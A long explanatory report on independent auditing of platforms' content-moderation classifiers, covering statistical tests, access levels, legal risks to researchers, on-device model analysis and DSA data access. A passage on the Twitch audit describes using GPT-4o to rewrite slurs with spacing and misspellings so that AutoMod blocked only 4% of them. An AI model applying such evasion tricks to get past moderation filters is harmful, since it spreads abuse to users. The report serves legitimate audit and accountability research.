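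Their remedy is to give every version the highest score that any equivalent version receives. Both versions now count as 0.85, so a platform with an average score of 0.20 can be showing harmful posts at most 23.5% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.85). Someone first has to decide which versions are equivalent, and Burnat and Davidson tested the idea only on synthetic data. An auditor of content classifiers can use a simpler form by testing each violation in several wordings and reporting the worst result alongside the average.

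### Who has to prove what

The law's starting assumption partly determines whether a result shows that a platform broke a rule. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a starting assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough.

Suppose a law required platforms to label at least 70% of AI-generated uploads (no such law exists), and the 59 uploads were independent tests of a single platform that labelled 36 of them. If the law presumed compliance, the auditor would have to show that the platform's true rate was below 70%. A platform with a true rate of exactly 70% would label 36 or fewer of the 59 about 9% of the time, so an auditor who accepted only a 5% risk of a false accusation could not find the platform in breach.

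If the law instead presumes that a platform does not comply, the platform has to show that it reaches 70%, and a result of 61% does not show this. Whether the platform passes on the same 59 uploads therefore depends on which presumption the law makes. With ten times as many uploads and the same labelling rate, it would fail under either presumption.

The presumption also affects what platforms disclose. A platform has little reason to hand over data that might help an auditor prove a breach, but if it has to prove its own compliance, it benefits from providing enough data to be convincing.

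Cen and Alur illustrate the confusion with a New York City law on automated hiring tools, under which bias audits must use enough data to be "statistically significant". The rules do not specify the starting assumption, and a significant result can only be evidence against that assumption. If the assumption is that the tool is fair, and the tool is in fact fair, no amount of data can be relied on to produce a significant result. For the same reason, a small audit that finds no significant difference between two groups has not shown that a platform treats them equally.

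Repeated testing causes the opposite error. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the platform treats everyone alike. Auditors who break their results down by target group, language and dataset should therefore report how many comparisons they made and check any surprising result with new test items.

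### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors with white-box access can examine the model's internal workings, search systematically for inputs that make it fail, and sometimes find evidence that a failure will not occur. In their example, a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics is unlikely to treat conservatives and liberals differently if nothing in its internal activity reveals which they are. A similar check on a hate-speech classifier might show that its internal activity does not reveal which religion a post mentions, which would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a few hundred matched pairs.

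They also want what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. For social media platforms, this may matter more than access to the model itself. It could show that a company knew about a weakness, what it would have cost to fix, and who decided not to. In the Japanese case, an outside auditor who repeated the popular searches would have seen fewer scams and might have praised Meta. Internal documents revealed the motive.

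One argument for outside testing is that it measures what users experience. A teenager who sees a self-harm video is no better off if the classifier recognised it but the threshold for acting on it was too high. Cen and Alur add that systems with the same training data or model design can behave very differently, so only tests of the finished system are direct evidence of its behaviour. Outside tests are also cheaper, protect trade secrets and continue to work when the technology changes. An auditor can send the same posts to Meta's new language models as to the classifiers they replace, whereas anyone who had studied the inside of the old classifiers would have to start again.

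Companies have their own reasons to prefer that auditors test their systems from outside. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice. Their argument is weakest on manipulation. They write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but a platform that recognises the auditor can give it different results. They leave that problem to future work.

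Both papers also assume that the auditor can query the model directly. Someone with an ordinary TikTok account has less access, because the visible result may come from a blocklist or a human reviewer instead of the model. The moderation APIs come much closer to the black-box access that both papers assume.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim, and legal duties differ greatly in this respect.

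| Legal question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a platform remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, as US law requires? | The times of the request and the removal |
| Does a platform display provenance data, as California will require? | Uploads of files with valid Content Credentials |
| Are a platform's measures against a systemic risk effective under the DSA? | Error rates on relevant posts, and how many people saw the ones it missed |
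| Does a platform enforce its own rules diligently under the DSA? | A pattern of errors, along with staffing, procedures and the response to known faults |
| Did a platform break the DSA intentionally or negligently? | Mainly internal documents and testimony |

Outsiders can gather most of the evidence for the first two questions. For the third, they can measure errors but usually not how many people saw the posts across the platform. The last two concern the company's conduct, and test posts provide only weak evidence of that. A careful platform could still miss many violating posts because the material is difficult, while a system that nobody checks could catch most of them.

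Auditors with inside access still need outside tests. Godinot and colleagues cite cases in which the data companies shared with researchers contained errors or did not reflect what users saw. An auditor who receives a model from a platform also has to know that the platform really uses it. A simple check is to post items through ordinary accounts and see whether the platform treats them as the model predicts.

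## Legal and ethical risks of outside testing

Many useful tests break the rules of the platform they test. Platforms generally forbid fake accounts, automated data collection without permission, and material such as hate speech. Digitalt Ansvar deliberately broke such rules with invented Instagram profiles, as did Global Witness with false election advertisements.

An auditor who obeyed every rule could post only permitted material, and so could measure how often a system wrongly flags acceptable posts but not how often it misses prohibited ones. Tests of whether platforms label AI-generated images are a partial exception, because platforms allow most of these images, though some require users to declare them.

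### Thirty developer accounts

In their audit of Twitch, Shukla and colleagues registered their bots with burner phone numbers, their own numbers and alias email addresses. They needed 30 developer accounts because Twitch kept banning them. They acknowledge posting material that broke Twitch's terms.

Twitch had good reason to be suspicious of groups of new accounts posting slurs at a steady pace. In 2021, attackers had carried out "hate raids" on its streamers, choosing targets by their demographic characteristics. Accounts run by a university look much the same as those of people preparing another raid, so Twitch could not safely have exempted every account that claimed to be doing research.

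Banning a researcher's accounts is the simplest penalty for a platform to impose, since it doesn't require going to court. A ban can interrupt an audit, and a researcher who registers test accounts with a personal phone number may also risk having their personal account banned.

### What Sandvig v. Barr decided

Shukla and colleagues say they acted within the limits set by *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case that they say "protects such research activity". The ruling is narrower than that because it concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access.

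The researchers in that case wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job-seekers and employers. The sites' terms forbade false profiles, so the researchers feared prosecution. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, DC, concluded that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the Act. He then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research.

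The ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not address the law in India, where part of the Twitch team worked. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but did not decide whether written terms alone can make part of a computer off-limits.

Opening new accounts after a ban is riskier than breaking a platform's terms once. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. An automatic ban is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, but *Sandvig* offers little protection to an auditor who has received such a letter.

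A platform can also sue for breach of contract, which *Sandvig* did not address. In 2022 an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, however, a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts.

### Meta and the NYU Ad Observatory

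Platforms may object to outside research even when the researchers post nothing. In 2020, Facebook told Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University to stop collecting data with a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers installed the extension, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and its explanations of why they were seeing them. The university's Ad Observatory used the data to study political advertising, including advertisements that Facebook had failed to identify as political.

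The researchers carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its data tools. It did not sue, so no court has ruled on the dispute. Their group, Cybersecurity for Democracy, worked with Global Witness the following year to test election advertisements.

Facebook said it was protecting privacy, because the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. Volunteers who agree to share what is on their screens cannot consent for the other people who appear there. The concern was plausible, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users that was gathered through an academic's personality quiz.

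But the argument was weaker for this tool, which collected advertisements, not friends' posts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported the extension. Facebook also cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

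### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports concluding that X's practices encouraged hate speech and misinformation. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of an anti-hacking law, according to EFF, which supported CCDH in the case.

The dispute was partly about how CCDH had obtained its data. X objected to CCDH's use of Brandwatch, a third-party tool for analysing social media posts, and said CCDH had gained unauthorised access to nonpublic data. Michigan Public (2024) reported that X's lawyer also argued that the case was about safety. The judge, Charles Breyer, was unconvinced and said he could think of little "more antithetical to the First Amendment" than silencing people over information that was already public.

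Breyer dismissed X's claims on 25 March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, had joined EFF and others in arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or recover damages for reputational harm. X mainly wanted compensation for advertising it had lost after the reports, not for the cost of someone copying its posts, so the dismissal is less help to an auditor whose software overloads a website or exposes private data.

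X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. CCDH has been winning, but it has had to defend itself for more than three years, which many smaller groups could not afford.

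### US visa restrictions

Foreign researchers in the US have also had to worry about their immigration status. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. The government said the restrictions were meant to protect Americans' freedom of speech. Its original examples of censorship were mostly government actions, such as threatening people with arrest or fining platforms.

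*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the policy then grew. In December 2025, the State Department told consular officers to examine the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff. If an applicant had worked in a field such as fact-checking, content moderation or combating misinformation, officers were to try to find the applicant ineligible.

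Later that month, Rubio barred five people from the US: the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, CCDH's chief executive Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. Ahmed was a permanent resident of the US, and a court temporarily blocked his detention. The public reasons for the five decisions included a report on hate speech and a petition for researchers to have access to platform data, the kind of work many auditors do.

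The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which researchers founded after Facebook's dispute with the NYU team, challenged the policy in March 2026. It has about 500 members in 47 countries. The government's lawyers said the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments censor speech, and that someone who simply argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear".

Judge James Boasberg ruled on 14 July 2026 that the government's own actions did not fit this description. The government had not linked the researchers and nonprofit leaders among the five to any use of a foreign government's power. The policy also put only one side of the debate at risk, since foreigners who called for less moderation had no similar reason to worry. Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating by viewpoint, and suspended it while the case continues.

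The ruling is preliminary. Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech, and he did not decide whether any of the five may enter or stay in the country. The suspension extends beyond the coalition's members, but he refused to issue a separate order against retaliation because the coalition had not shown a concrete enough threat.

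In late October 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* listed no appeal, and the parties were still arguing over the coalition's request to clarify the order. The institute is one of the two organisations representing the coalition.

The policy had already affected research. The coalition suspended its in-person events in the US, and some members narrowed their work or stopped speaking publicly. One member skipped the coalition's 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry, according to a passage of the ruling that Masnick quotes in *Trust & safety*. US citizens were affected too, because their foreign colleagues withdrew from joint projects.

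### Collecting public data in the EU

EU law protects some collection of public data, but it gives auditors no general exemption from platforms' terms. The DSA gives qualifying researchers a right to public data from the largest platforms, but it doesn't expressly allow them to create fake accounts or post forbidden material.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy material for automated analysis (text and data mining) in scientific research, provided they have lawful access to it. A contract cannot take this right away. A university can rely on it more easily than a newspaper or campaign group, which may not count as a research organisation. Other users have a weaker right, which copyright holders can exclude by reserving their rights.

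Collecting public posts raises data protection issues as well as copyright ones, because a public post is still personal data if it identifies someone. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a researcher needs a legal basis for collecting this data and has to keep it secure. Posts that reveal someone's religion, health or political opinions have extra protection. The GDPR relaxes some duties for research. For example, researchers may not have to inform each person in a large dataset individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

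Suppose a university collects 10,000 public posts to measure how much hate speech a platform misses. The university may be able to justify storing and annotating them, but it would find it much harder to defend publishing the usernames of everyone whose post an annotator called hateful. The annotators could be wrong, and the audit is about the platform, not those users.

### Protecting users, annotators and moderators

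A test can harm the people it is meant to protect. If an auditor publishes a false voting date to see whether a platform removes it, someone may believe it. Auditors can avoid this by testing in closed channels, such as the Twitch team's private streams, or by withdrawing advertisements before they run, as Global Witness does. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their AI-generated files publicly, but the scenes were harmless and the researchers soon deleted the files.

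These precautions can make the results less realistic, and auditors who delete test posts quickly will miss slow moderation, such as Bluesky's labelling of "rude" posts. Auditors can reasonably leave a harmless synthetic video online for a month, but not a convincing call for violence.

Annotators have to read or watch the material to do their job. The Twitch researchers all knew what the work involved and agreed to view the material. They also used existing datasets, which reduced their need to write new hateful messages. In larger studies, people may spend weeks reading abuse, sometimes about a group they belong to, and consent means less if a student or contractor cannot afford to refuse. Research teams can limit daily hours, blur images until an annotator needs to see the detail, and let people stop without losing pay.

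A platform's moderators have not agreed to take part in an outside test. If software sends a staged self-harm image to human review, a moderator has to look at it and may not know it is staged. Reviewing it also takes time away from reports about real people. A few dozen images will hardly matter to a large platform, but thousands might, so auditors should not send more than they need.

### Material that outsiders cannot post

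Some material is illegal to possess or share, whatever the purpose. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, for which US law has no general exception for independent auditors. Uploading such an image is a crime even if the account is private. Many countries' laws also cover realistic synthetic images, including those made with AI.

Outsiders therefore cannot use a controlled upload to measure how much of this material a platform catches. They can report what they come across, as the Tech Transparency Project did with advertisements on Meta's platforms, but this does not show how much the platform blocked. They also have to avoid downloading or sharing the images as evidence. A hotline or police force with legal authority to handle the images is better placed to investigate.

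For other sensitive material, auditors can sometimes find a safe substitute, such as Digitalt Ansvar's staged self-harm pictures. To test the removal of non-consensual intimate images, an adult could post a picture of themselves from one account and request its removal from another. They would still need to check the law and the platform's rules. A false statement in the removal request could also create a legal problem.

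### Publishing weaknesses

An audit can also teach people how to evade moderation. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o alter 50 sensitive phrases in six ways, such as adding spaces and changing the spelling. AutoMod blocked all the unaltered phrases but only 4% of those altered by some of the methods. The researchers published their code and data.

They argue that these tricks were already well known and that anyone determined to spread hate on Twitch would probably have found them. This is convincing for simple misspellings, which people have used against word filters for decades, but it would be less so for a new trick that defeated every self-harm classifier. In that case, an auditor could publish the error rate and a general description, and give the exact examples only to the platform and to researchers who need to check the result.

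Telling the platform before publication, as the Twitch auditors did, gives it a chance to fix the problems. Security researchers commonly do the same with software flaws. An auditor can avoid special treatment by finishing the measurements before telling the platform, and can then set a publication date that leaves it time to respond without giving it a veto over the results.

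## What access beyond the public app adds

Some auditors study the app's code and learn more about a platform's classifiers than they could from an ordinary account. Researchers can also request data under the DSA, and commercial audit firms can examine a company's systems from inside.

### Models inside the phone app

Some classifiers run on the user's phone instead of the company's servers, so anyone who controls the phone can observe them running. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) did this with the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*.

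The researchers modified the part of Android that runs apps so that it logged the apps' function calls, including their inputs and outputs. They searched the logs for signs of machine learning, such as lists of values between 0 and 1, and traced the surrounding code to find where an image entered the model and where the scores came out. Then they ran tens of thousands of test images through the models inside the working apps, without copying the models, and recorded the scores.

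TikTok's model estimated the age and sex of anyone in view whenever the camera was on, even if the user had not chosen a filter. To test it, the researchers displayed photographs of faces on a screen in front of the phone. They used 44,903 images from FairFace, a public dataset that gives each person's age range, sex and ethnicity.

The model greatly overestimated the ages of young children. For those aged 0 to 2, the median estimate was 13, TikTok's usual minimum age. An age check based on this model alone would therefore have let about half of them through. The median estimates became accurate only at around age 40. Among younger people, the model estimated age best for Asian faces. Its estimates of sex were least certain for Black people.

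Instagram's model ran when a user chose a photo or recorded a video for a Reel, the app's short video format, before the user posted it. It scored each image from 0 to 1 on 512 concepts, including objects, animals, hairstyles and nudity, and the app kept the ten highest scores for further processing. The researchers generated images of men and women from four ethnic groups, with and without certain features, and checked most of them by hand. The table shows the ROC AUC for five features, a measure of how well the scores separated images with the feature from those without it.

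| Feature | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 78% (Asian women) | 94% (white men) |
| Sunglasses | 82% (Indian women) | 96% (white men) |
| Blond hair | 72% (white men) | 98% (Black women) |
| Long hair | 65% (white women) | 83% (Black women) |
| Braids | 15% (Indian women) | 84% (white men) |

The gaps are large, but no group did worst on every feature. The result for braids on Indian women is far below the 50% expected by chance, so the model usually scored the images without braids higher.

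West and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and compared scores for concepts that should have been unrelated to the face. "Great wall of china" scored highest on average for Asian women, and "nudity" for white men. Instagram might wrongly flag more portraits of white men as a result, but only if it used the nudity score in moderation and the difference pushed some portraits over a threshold.

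The researchers did not find out what either company does with the scores. On-device analysis can show what an app extracts from an image and how accurately, but it can't show the thresholds or the classifiers on the company's servers. The apps may also behave differently under observation, since both seemed to run fewer functions when the researchers attached their monitoring tool.

Users seem to know little about these models. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 adults in the US and let them try both models on their own faces. The participants had not known what the models extracted or when they ran. They objected to TikTok analysing the camera feed without telling them, and the number of concepts in Instagram's output confused them. Eight of the 17 who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the last interview said they had changed their behaviour.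 The researchers recruited everyone through one university's mailing list and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show how most users would react.

### Research APIs

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Platforms mostly do this through research APIs, which return posts in bulk along with details such as captions and view counts. Researchers have to apply first. About a quarter of applications to X succeed, compared with about three quarters at TikTok, according to Snurblog, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns.

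Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what users see is available to researchers. They collected more than 4,000 posts using two sock puppet accounts that followed politics, one on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and the other on TikTok's For You feed around the 2025 German election. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts through the official research tools and found about 75% of those from TikTok and 50% of those from Instagram.

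The TikTok figure may reflect deletions more than any limit in the API. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the posts were no longer available on TikTok itself, which would account for nearly all of the quarter that was missing. On Instagram, the main cause seems to have been a minimum number of followers. Meta has lowered this minimum twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the posts each minimum would exclude.

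| Minimum followers | When Meta introduced it | Share of posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.5% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.5% |

Meta's tool therefore probably covers much more of Instagram now than the 50% suggests.

The lost posts are a more lasting problem for auditors, because researchers cannot use the APIs to check whether a platform's removals were right. Only 54% of the political posts from TikTok were still online in March 2025, compared with 79% of the others, and the API gives no reason when a post is missing. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the API, so researchers never see videos that TikTok removes before then. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that later become unavailable.

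Missing metadata matters even more for audits of AI labels. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields of data, while Meta's API offered 100. Fields missing from the API include "gen_ai_detection_method", which may record how Instagram identified AI content, and "integrity_review_decision", which may record the result of a moderation review. Meta does not document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer inferred their meaning from the names.

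If they are right, an ordinary browser receives evidence that the official research tool does not provide. The first of these fields might establish where a label came from, which upload tests often fail to show. An auditor could check this by removing an image's metadata and seeing whether the field's value changes.

Request limits are less of an obstacle for a study of posts. Meta allows 500,000 records a week and TikTok 100,000 a day, far more than most teams could annotate. A study of comments could reach the limit quickly, however, because Meta also caps comments at 500,000 a week, and each of the ten most discussed posts in the sample had at least 240,000.

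Bekavac and Mayer could check the APIs only by collecting posts independently, which the platforms' terms restrict, and comparing them with the API data. The European Commission's decision against X confirms that a platform cannot ban scraping by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

### Vetted access to internal data

Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that is not public. For a study of classifiers, this could include scores, thresholds and copies of removed posts. With a random sample of posts and their scores, a researcher could tell a weak model from a threshold that is too high.

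To get the data, a researcher first applies for "vetted researcher" status from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, makes the final decision. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that 15 of the 25 services then designated under the DSA's strictest rules were based in Ireland.

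Researchers could first use this route in late October 2025, when a delegated act (a supplementary law with the detailed rules) took effect and the application portal opened. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content and AI features.

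By mid-September 2026, the coordinators had approved no applications, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller said that coordinators ask applicants several rounds of questions before they even consider approval.

In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or that they would keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But internal data can reveal a great deal about individual users, so a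 regulator has good reason to be strict about security.

Even after a request is approved, the data may take time to arrive. A platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, also lists mediation and appeals as possible steps. Platforms could plausibly object to revealing their thresholds because doing so might help people write posts that score just below them.

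Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms tend to interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. A table of average scores would be little help in checking whether individual decisions were right.

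### Audits that platforms pay for

Commercial auditors already have the inside access that vetted researchers are waiting for. Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, for which platforms must give the auditing firm access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

The DSA tries to limit the conflict of interest that arises when a platform chooses and pays its auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. An auditor also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

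The firm examines whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the firm must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to report what it has done about them and justify any it rejects. The public can read the audit report, although the platform may remove confidential information.

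These audit opinions concern compliance, so they reveal little about how accurate a classifier is. Because Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, an audit firm could conclude that YouTube met its reporting duty by reporting a recall of 0.0015, if YouTube had calculated the figure properly. Article 37 also does not require the firm to publish its own estimate of a classifier's recall.

An audit firm would be well placed to check whether the platform's published figures were right, because it could have annotators judge a random sample that included posts the platform had removed.

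### Checking Meta's figure for its newer AI

Companies also choose which accuracy figures to publish. In November 2026, the Guardian reported Meta's claim that its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. This is a relative figure, so it could be true at very different error rates. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, the AI makes 87, but if they make ten, it makes about nine.

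The figure also combines two kinds of mistake. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but two thirds more wrongful removals.

| Mistakes per 1,000 decisions | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 40 | 67 |
| Missed violations | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

Both columns could describe the same classifier at different thresholds. In that case, whether the AI is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a user whose posts are repeatedly removed may disagree with Meta about that.

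To check the claim, an independent auditor would need:

- the number of decisions and of each kind of mistake, for both people and AI;
- the test posts, and an explanation of how Meta chose them, since it may have tested the AI only on cases that suit it;
- Meta's ground truth and the instructions its annotators followed;
- details of the human reviewers, including how much time they had, because a hurried contractor is easier to beat than a specialist;
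- separate results for each language and type of violation.

The test would also have to be large enough. If an auditor gives people and AI separate random samples, the number of posts needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If people are wrong 10% of the time and the AI 8.7%, each sample needs about 7,900 posts. With error rates of 1% and 0.87%, it needs about 86,000. An auditor could usually manage with fewer by giving both the same posts.

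Meta could easily run a test of this size, and a vetted researcher or an audit firm could do it with Meta's records. An outsider using the public app could not, because the app does not show which decisions people made. A lower error rate could still mean more mistakes in total. If the AI made twice as many decisions as the people it replaced, a 13% lower rate would result in 74% more mistakes.

### Querying a platform's models privately

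Platforms often cite users' privacy and their own trade secrets as reasons to limit access. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose a way for auditors to query a platform's models without seeing private user data or trade secrets. They designed it for relevance estimators, which predict how relevant a post or advertisement is to a particular user.

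Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform favours men when it chooses who sees a job advertisement. The auditor submits the advertisement with a list of users whose sex the auditor knows. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, adds random noise and returns the noisy scores as a distribution. The auditor then compares the scores for men and women, without receiving the model, its code or its training data.

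The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person. In its standard form, the limit is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's data, M is the noisy calculation, and S is any set of possible results. A small ε means that each result is almost as likely with that person's data as without it, so the auditor can learn very little about that person. More privacy requires a smaller ε and therefore more noise.

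Noise makes each score less informative, but it tends to average out over many people, so an auditor can reach the same statistical confidence with a larger sample. Imana and colleagues calculated the increase for equality of opportunity, a measure of fairness in job advertising that compares groups only among people qualified for the job. The sample typically has to be about four times as large as it would be without noise, and never more than 6.34 times as large.

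Those multipliers would not carry over directly to a content classifier, which mainly scores the post and not the person who sees it. If auditors wrote the test posts themselves, the scores would reveal nothing private about users, so the platform would not need to add noise to protect them. It might still limit the number of queries, because unlimited access to exact scores would help people learn how to evade the classifier. Tests on real users' private messages or removed posts would need some privacy protection, and someone would have to calculate new multipliers for them.

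The design also depends on the platform returning honest scores. Imana and colleagues had not built the full system when they published the final version of their paper in 2023, and said they would need a platform's collaboration to build it.

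## How audit findings reach regulators and change platforms

Auditors cannot order a platform to change its classifiers. Their results have an effect only if the platform acts voluntarily or a regulator or court forces it to. The European Commission has recently brought cases about scams, children's accounts and researchers' access to data, but in announcing them it did not cite any outside test of a classifier as evidence.

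### From a reported advertisement to a formal complaint

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, followed most of the usual route in its campaign against financial scams. From December 2025 to March 2026, BEUC and consumer groups in 13 countries looked for fraudulent advertisements on the platforms of Meta, TikTok and Google and reported 893 of them to the companies. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received, according to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*. Google removed 60% of the advertisements reported to it. TikTok removed 21% and said that 37% had gone before it could review them. Together, the three companies removed 27% of the reported advertisements and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google*.

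This test measured how the companies handled reports. It could not measure recall, the share of scams their software catches, because every advertisement in it was already running. The groups also decided for themselves which advertisements were fraudulent, so the companies may have been right to reject some of the reports.

On 21 May 2026, BEUC and 29 of its members complained to the Commission and to national regulators. Their letter, BEUC's *Consumer Groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026), relies on Article 53 of the DSA, which lets users, and organisations acting for them, complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. That coordinator can pass the complaint to the coordinator in the country where the platform is based.

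The complaint also brought press coverage, which made the companies respond publicly. Foo of Reuters reported Google's claim that it blocks over 99% of advertisements that break its rules before anyone sees them. Meta said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's 92%, like its 99.7% figure for self-harm posts, leaves out what the company missed, so it does not contradict BEUC's result.

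The Commission can request information from the largest platforms, open formal investigations and issue preliminary findings, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services it supervises this way. Outsiders can complain at any stage. The Commission had opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, so BEUC was asking it to speed up an existing investigation.

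The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Preliminary findings | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: scam advertisements | 3 December 2026 | Meta can reply |
| Meta: children under 13 | 29 April 2026 | Apparently no final decision |
| Meta: reporting and appeals | 24 October 2025 | Binding commitments, due by the end of March 2027 |
| Meta: researchers' access to data | 24 October 2025 | Unclear |
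| TikTok: researchers' access to data | 24 October 2025 | Apparently still under investigation |
| X: researchers' access, advertising repository and blue checkmarks | July 2024 | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court |

### Scam advertisements at Meta

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission alleges that Meta did not properly assess how likely and severe the risk of scam advertisements was. For example, it says Meta did not sufficiently examine a common tactic in which scammers use AI-generated or altered media to make public figures appear to have profited from an investment.

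It also says Meta did too little to reduce the risk, which had stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta allegedly failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. Users who noticed the scams did not have adequate tools to report them.

The Commission says that millions of deceptive advertisements received billions of impressions in the EU. These totals show the scale of the problem but not the error rate of Meta's software, because they don't include the scams that Meta blocked or the honest advertisements it rejected. The error rate may matter less than the totals here, because a system that catches 99% of scams can still expose millions of people to the rest if scammers submit enough of them.

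The Commission describes its evidence only in general terms. It used public evidence from outside Meta, "internal responses", Meta's answers to requests for information, and complaints that it received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* says that the Commission's findings follow evidence BEUC had shared. The Austrian group Arbeiterkammer took part in BEUC's test, and the Czech group dTest supported its complaint, so regulators in those countries may have passed on material from the campaign. But they could equally have passed on complaints from individual users. BEUC's evidence plausibly contributed, and it closely matches the allegation about poor reporting tools, but the support for a connection is circumstantial, and the Commission does not mention BEUC or its test.

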